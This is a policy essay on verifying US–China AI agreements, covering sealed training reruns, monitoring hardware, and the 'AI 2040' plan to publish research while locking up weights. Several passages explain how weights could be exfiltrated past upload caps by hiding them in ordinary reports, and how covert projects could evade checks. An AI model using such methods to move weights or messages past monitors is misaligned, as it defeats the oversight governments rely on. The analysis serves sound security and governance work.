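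The work presents these checks partly as a rehearsal for later AI agreements, but China may not see them that way if they are first used to enforce an American ban on sales to China. They would work better as part of an exchange. Baker and colleagues observe that if the United States could verify how other countries used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Amodei's plan rules out such an exchange by keeping the export controls, although access to chips is one of the few things China clearly wants and the United States could offer.

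Deciding how many hidden chips are too many is a political choice, and Daley thinks opponents of an agreement would exploit this. During the talks on banning nuclear tests, scientists found that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, but opponents of a ban assumed the worst and concluded that nobody could verify one. A treaty on AI training would face the same argument over each imaginable way of hiding a run, and some of the objections would be sound.

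### Whose chips, and who holds the switch

The sealed building needs computers that neither side has rigged. American chips could contain a hidden way for US intelligence to read the weights they process, and China could fear this even if it were untrue. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. To address this, each state could supply half the computers, and both halves could repeat every segment. If the two results agree, each state can trust them as long as its own machines are sound. But chips of different designs round numbers differently, so the test would have to tolerate larger mismatches than a rerun on identical chips.

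This arrangement protects the accuracy of the result better than it protects the secrets. The United States could still rig a computer to send a Chinese model out of the building, so both governments would have to be confident that the walls and cables were secure. If the amount of data leaving the building were capped, as MIRI suggests, each side would at least need to check only the points where data leaves.

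A monitoring system can also give its operators too much power. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They urge particular care with devices that can enforce a rule as well as check it. If a device can switch off a data centre when it detects a violation, whoever controls it could also do so in a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also think better lie detection, which would make interviews more useful, could be abused. A government that acquired it for a treaty could use it on its own citizens.

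*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification could help people who want to evade it. Daley proposes publishing some tests and giving the most sensitive ones to a panel that both sides trust, which would release its conclusions and margins of error. Outsiders would then be in the same position as readers of METR's report on Anthropic, except that the panel would include people who wanted to find fault.

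### The missing trials

In 2025, Baker and colleagues called for pilot programmes and for teams that would try to defeat the monitoring equipment. The 2026 proposals were not yet at that stage. The traffic recorder was a schematic, and *How to Catch a GPU* covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. The summits in September and November produced a dialogue, a channel and a principle about military decisions, but no test of a monitoring device.

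An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. Daley takes this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but doubts that anyone working on AI has that long. Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

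The two governments could begin with a model that anyone can download, which has no secret weights to steal. The safety institutes recognised this when they chose Llama for their first joint exercise. Each side would train a small version of the model in a sealed building, plant violations in some segments of the training run, and see whether the other side's checks found them. A separate team would try to get a marked file out of the building. If it succeeded, only a public file would have leaked, and the governments would know which part of the design to repair before a company brought in a model with secret weights.

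## Publishing AI research while locking up model weights

The sealed rerun and the cable taps would let the United States and China check each other's data centres without revealing how their companies train models. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, instead recommends that both countries publish almost all AI research, including training methods, and lock up little except the model weights.

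The project is a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. Its earlier one, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and millions of people read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The group expects superintelligence in 2030 if nothing changes. Its new scenario is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. Companies keep training larger models with more chips, in data centres that both governments monitor. Regulators hold back improvements in training methods, because the group fears that AI could otherwise improve its own methods faster than anyone could control.

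### Four arrangements

The paper sets three conditions for any arrangement. Each government must be able to check how the other uses its compute without relying on its word. The weights must be safe even from thieves who work for a state. The public must still be able to use the best models. According to the paper, people learn much more about a model by using it than by reading test results.

They compare four arrangements, which differ mainly in what may leave a data centre where companies develop new models.

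| Arrangement | Who sees the research | What may leave the research data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Almost anything except weights and some data, at a limited speed; weights, but only to the data centres that serve customers |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers on site, and American and Chinese auditors | Reports that both sides have approved; researchers going home; weights, as above |
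| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who have to stay on site | Weights, as above, and nothing else |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, since there is none | Nothing |

Under filtered transparency, as with METR's report on Anthropic, a few outsiders see the evidence and everyone else reads a redacted account of it. Both governments would have to approve the text, and they could choose how much to cut. If they cut very little, the public would learn nearly as much as under total transparency.

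Protecting algorithms requires much harsher restrictions. Researchers can carry a training method out in their heads, so they are not allowed to leave or send messages. The auditors cannot publish reports either, because someone could hide pieces of the weights in the wording. Each government would therefore have to trust its own auditors to make the right decisions without being able to supervise them.

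Verifying a ban requires the least access, because inspectors would compare declared compute with what they found at each site and would not need to see any code. In the scenario, the two countries stop large-scale research for about six months in 2029, then allow it again.

### Three databases

Under total research transparency, companies still own their data centres, but the scenario separates research from service. Serving data centres run approved models for chatbots, agents and robots. Anyone can send them a request, and only checked answers may come out. Research data centres do the training and the experiments. Several companies' research buildings stand together on one campus, where American and Chinese monitors make sure that each company records its work in three databases:

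- The opaque database holds the weights, the numbers a model calculates internally as it runs, and some of the training data and settings. No person may look inside it, including the company's own staff.
- The internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and reasoning traces. Only people on the campus can read it directly.
- The public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus, and anyone can read it.

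Suppose a researcher at a Brazilian university suspects that a Chinese company's new training method makes models more deceptive. The researcher asks an AI on the campus to search the internal database and write a 50-kilobyte report. The campus sends out only about one megabyte a second in total, so the researcher bids for a share of that capacity in a continuous auction. When the report leaves, a copy goes into the public database, where rival companies and governments can read it. The researcher could also rent chips on the campus and experiment on the half-trained model, on the same terms as the company's own staff.

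The authors expect this arrangement to make nearly every training method public almost at once. It would do much less to protect the privacy of people who use AI. In the scenario, guards carry records of work in dangerous fields, such as pandemic research, to the campus for safety researchers to study. Most ordinary use could leave a record too. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read almost anything people asked an AI, and that nothing in the deal would make them keep their privacy promises.

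### Eleven days for a model, a millisecond for an idea

The cap on outgoing data, like the limit Anthropic already uses, relies on the large size of the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* had described this approach earlier. At one megabyte a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 11.6 days. A 10-megabyte program would take ten seconds, and a one-kilobyte note would take a thousandth of a second. A note that size holds about 150 words, which is enough to explain many algorithmic secrets.

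A thief could not use the whole connection for 11.6 days unnoticed, because other people would be bidding for it and everything sent would appear in public. The thief would have to hide the weights inside ordinary reports. If hidden data made up 1% of the traffic, a terabyte would take a little over three years to leave, and at 0.1% it would take about 32 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. For a terabyte, that is true only if the thief can hide very little data in the traffic. At the connection's full speed, a model would have to be a thousand times larger to take that long.

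The public database would also make such a theft easier to complete. The outside accomplice would need only the public copy of each report and the key to the hidden message, not a secret link to the campus. But anyone could search the reports for signs of hidden data.

The data centres that serve customers are a weaker point, because they also hold the weights and could not operate under such a cap. They would have to rely on re-running answers, as Rinberg and colleagues propose. A cap on the research campus would not prevent distillation, because distillers need only the answers that customers receive.

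### How much would leak

The authors roughly guess that 67% of progress in training methods would reach outsiders under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They based these guesses on what the progress consists of. A new architecture or a better way of adjusting the weights would spread because it is easy to describe. Large collections of training data and practice tasks are too big to get out easily, and some methods work only on huge numbers of chips or on one particular design. The authors say they are not security experts and would like security experts to make their own forecasts.

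The guesses suggest that redacting reports achieves little as long as researchers go home in the evening, because most of the expected leakage under filtered transparency happens that way. Expected leakage falls much further only when researchers must stay on site, and few good ones would agree to live like that for ten years.

The leaks matter because of covert projects. A member of the team, commenting under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, estimated that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. Better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. At the pace Kembery cites, with efficiency doubling every 8.4 months, a project that received every improvement would close a 30-fold gap in about five doublings, or three and a half years. If it received only part of each improvement and discovered nothing itself,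 it would take longer:

| Arrangement | Progress keeps its pace | Regulators halve the pace | Regulators cut it to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency (67% leaks) | 5 years | 10 years | 26 years |
| Filtered transparency (47%) | 7 years | 15 years | 37 years |
| Algorithmic security (14%) | 25 years | 49 years | 123 years |

This simple calculation covers only catching up with the models that existed when the deal began, and the project would have to keep its chips hidden and working throughout. But it shows that total transparency would require regulators to slow the discovery of new methods to about a fifth of its pace. Publishing everything would then help a covert project no more than locking up the researchers would if discovery continued at full pace.

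The authors rely on that remedy. They consider it extremely hard to keep algorithmic secrets from a determined state, so they would rather limit the discovery of new ones. In their scenario, most progress comes from adding chips, which, according to a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, don't spread to covert projects the way algorithms do. Regulators also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy.

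Some readers doubt that governments can do this. In the discussion under the *AI 2040* announcement, one imagines an Indian company publishing a paper too vague to replicate. By the time the American regulator has arranged a meeting, several other companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over a model that seems only slightly better. The reader guesses that regulation could at most halve the pace of progress. If so, a covert project could close the gap in about ten years, roughly when the scenario ends.

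### Why the authors accept the leak

The paper treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects. The two governments would have to decide which training methods to ban and when a model is safe enough to release. Under present levels of secrecy, the only experts who knew enough to advise them would work for the companies being regulated. Rival companies would have more reason to point out each other's mistakes, but they would all benefit from weak rules. If the evidence were public, anyone could find flaws in a company's argument that its model was safe, and a court could judge whether a regulator had acted fairly.

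Cotra's experience at METR supports this. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra says evaluators of four companies had to show in advance how each question related to the risk, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training and follow up on anything odd. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Cotra still expects to have to settle for outside auditing, because total transparency would wipe out very valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China.

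Publication would also get the evidence to outside researchers sooner. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it. It also claimed that publication would prevent a company from secretly training a model to favour its owner or its government, since the training record would be open to everyone.

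The authors also expect publication to weaken the incentive to race. Their example is a model that reasons without words, which might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. Companies may work on such models now because they fear that a rival will build one first. If all research were public, each company could see that no rival was trying, and its rivals would soon share any advantage it gained by trying.

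This argument is weaker than the one about scrutiny. The company that makes a discovery still gets to use it first, and researchers have always raced for credit as well as money. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its competitors built their businesses on it. According to a comment under the announcement, one of the plan's authors found the point about credit compelling and agreed that regulation, more than transparency, has to slow the discovery of new methods.

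Cheating on a monitored campus would become harder. A company trying to disguise a forbidden training run might learn what a few overworked auditors usually check, but it could not predict what thousands of strangers would look for in the same records. However, the strangers could not examine the records of an undeclared data centre.

Transparency could also hurt safety research. If a company had to publish the results of testing its own model for bad behaviour, it might run fewer tests or choose ones it expected to pass.

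### What happens if the deal fails

The team member who estimated the covert project's compute gave the project about a 10% chance of secretly matching top human experts before 2040, and in the same comment gave the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then. On these figures, the likelier danger is that the agreement no longer binds anyone and everyone has the published methods.

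Tom Davidson makes this objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, companies must publish new algorithms, and the governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. Banned algorithms would therefore pile up in public, and a state that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. The number of chips would also have grown about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The article estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. If the deal failed, the runaway would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would otherwise have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

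As a deterrent, the scenario places American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the United States. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because destroying the other's chips for cheating would mean losing its own. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall but would instead start by limiting chips and letting methods improve slowly under better security. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

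Published methods could help criminals even if the deal held. People have already downloaded many capable models, and a commenter on the announcement objects that a new technique might make those models dangerously capable. The scenario bans further advanced models with downloadable weights, but the ban does not affect existing ones. One possible reply is that regulators would steer companies towards techniques that need huge numbers of chips. That would help only if regulators recognised a dangerous technique before its discoverers published it, which they could not do on a campus where everything is public.

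In the scenario, a Chinese company gets early results in 2031 on models that keep learning after their release. Outsiders notice quickly, and American experts want a ban because safety tests done before release would no longer mean much. The idea would also be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The two presidents shout at each other and finally agree to prohibit it, but by then a covert project could have been reading about the results for weeks. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the passage to make a different point, that the agreement has no procedure for deciding what to ban. One of the authors replied that handling each case as it arose would still be better than the present situation.

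Another reader commenting on the announcement wants the opposite policy, with penalties for spreading new methods, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. This would slow everyone down, as intended. But as another commenter pointed out, if someone then found a very efficient method, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. Public criticism of the companies' safety arguments would also become harder.

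### Whether weights are like a key

The case for publishing AI research while guarding model weights resembles a rule of cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Security specialists generally distrust "security by obscurity", which means depending on a secret method, because methods get out and outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a secret design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes how security researchers worked out over decades, often against pressure from industry, when openness does more good than harm, and considers what AI researchers could learn from them.

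The rule suits the monitoring equipment well. One spy can defeat a seal or a cable tap that works only while its design is secret, and the inspectors may not find out. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for faults before a cheat exploits them, and only the device's signing key has to stay secret.

Someone who knows exactly how a cipher works is no closer to guessing a random key, but someone who knows how a company trained its model can train another one. The new model's weights would be different numbers, but that wouldn't matter if it worked as well. A key's owner can also replace it after a theft to protect later messages, whereas stolen weights keep working for whoever has them.

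When the methods are public, a shortage of chips is what stops outsiders from making their own weights. This barrier can be measured in bits, like the strength of an encryption key. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it, and modern ciphers commonly use 128 bits. A covert project with 30 times too little compute faces a barrier of about five bits, and each doubling in the efficiency of published methods removes one. Faster computers weaken ciphers in the same way, but a 128-bit key leaves a much larger margin.

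Oza, a reader who supports the plan, thinks that open algorithms, closed weights and monitored use are the right balance because training will probably still favour a small number of very large models, and those models will probably still reason in a chain of words that others can check. If someone found a way to train strong models on a few thousand chips, locking up the weights of the largest ones would no longer help much.

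A government that is unsure whether this will happen could begin with filtered transparency and publish more later. It could not do the reverse, because nobody can make a published method secret again.
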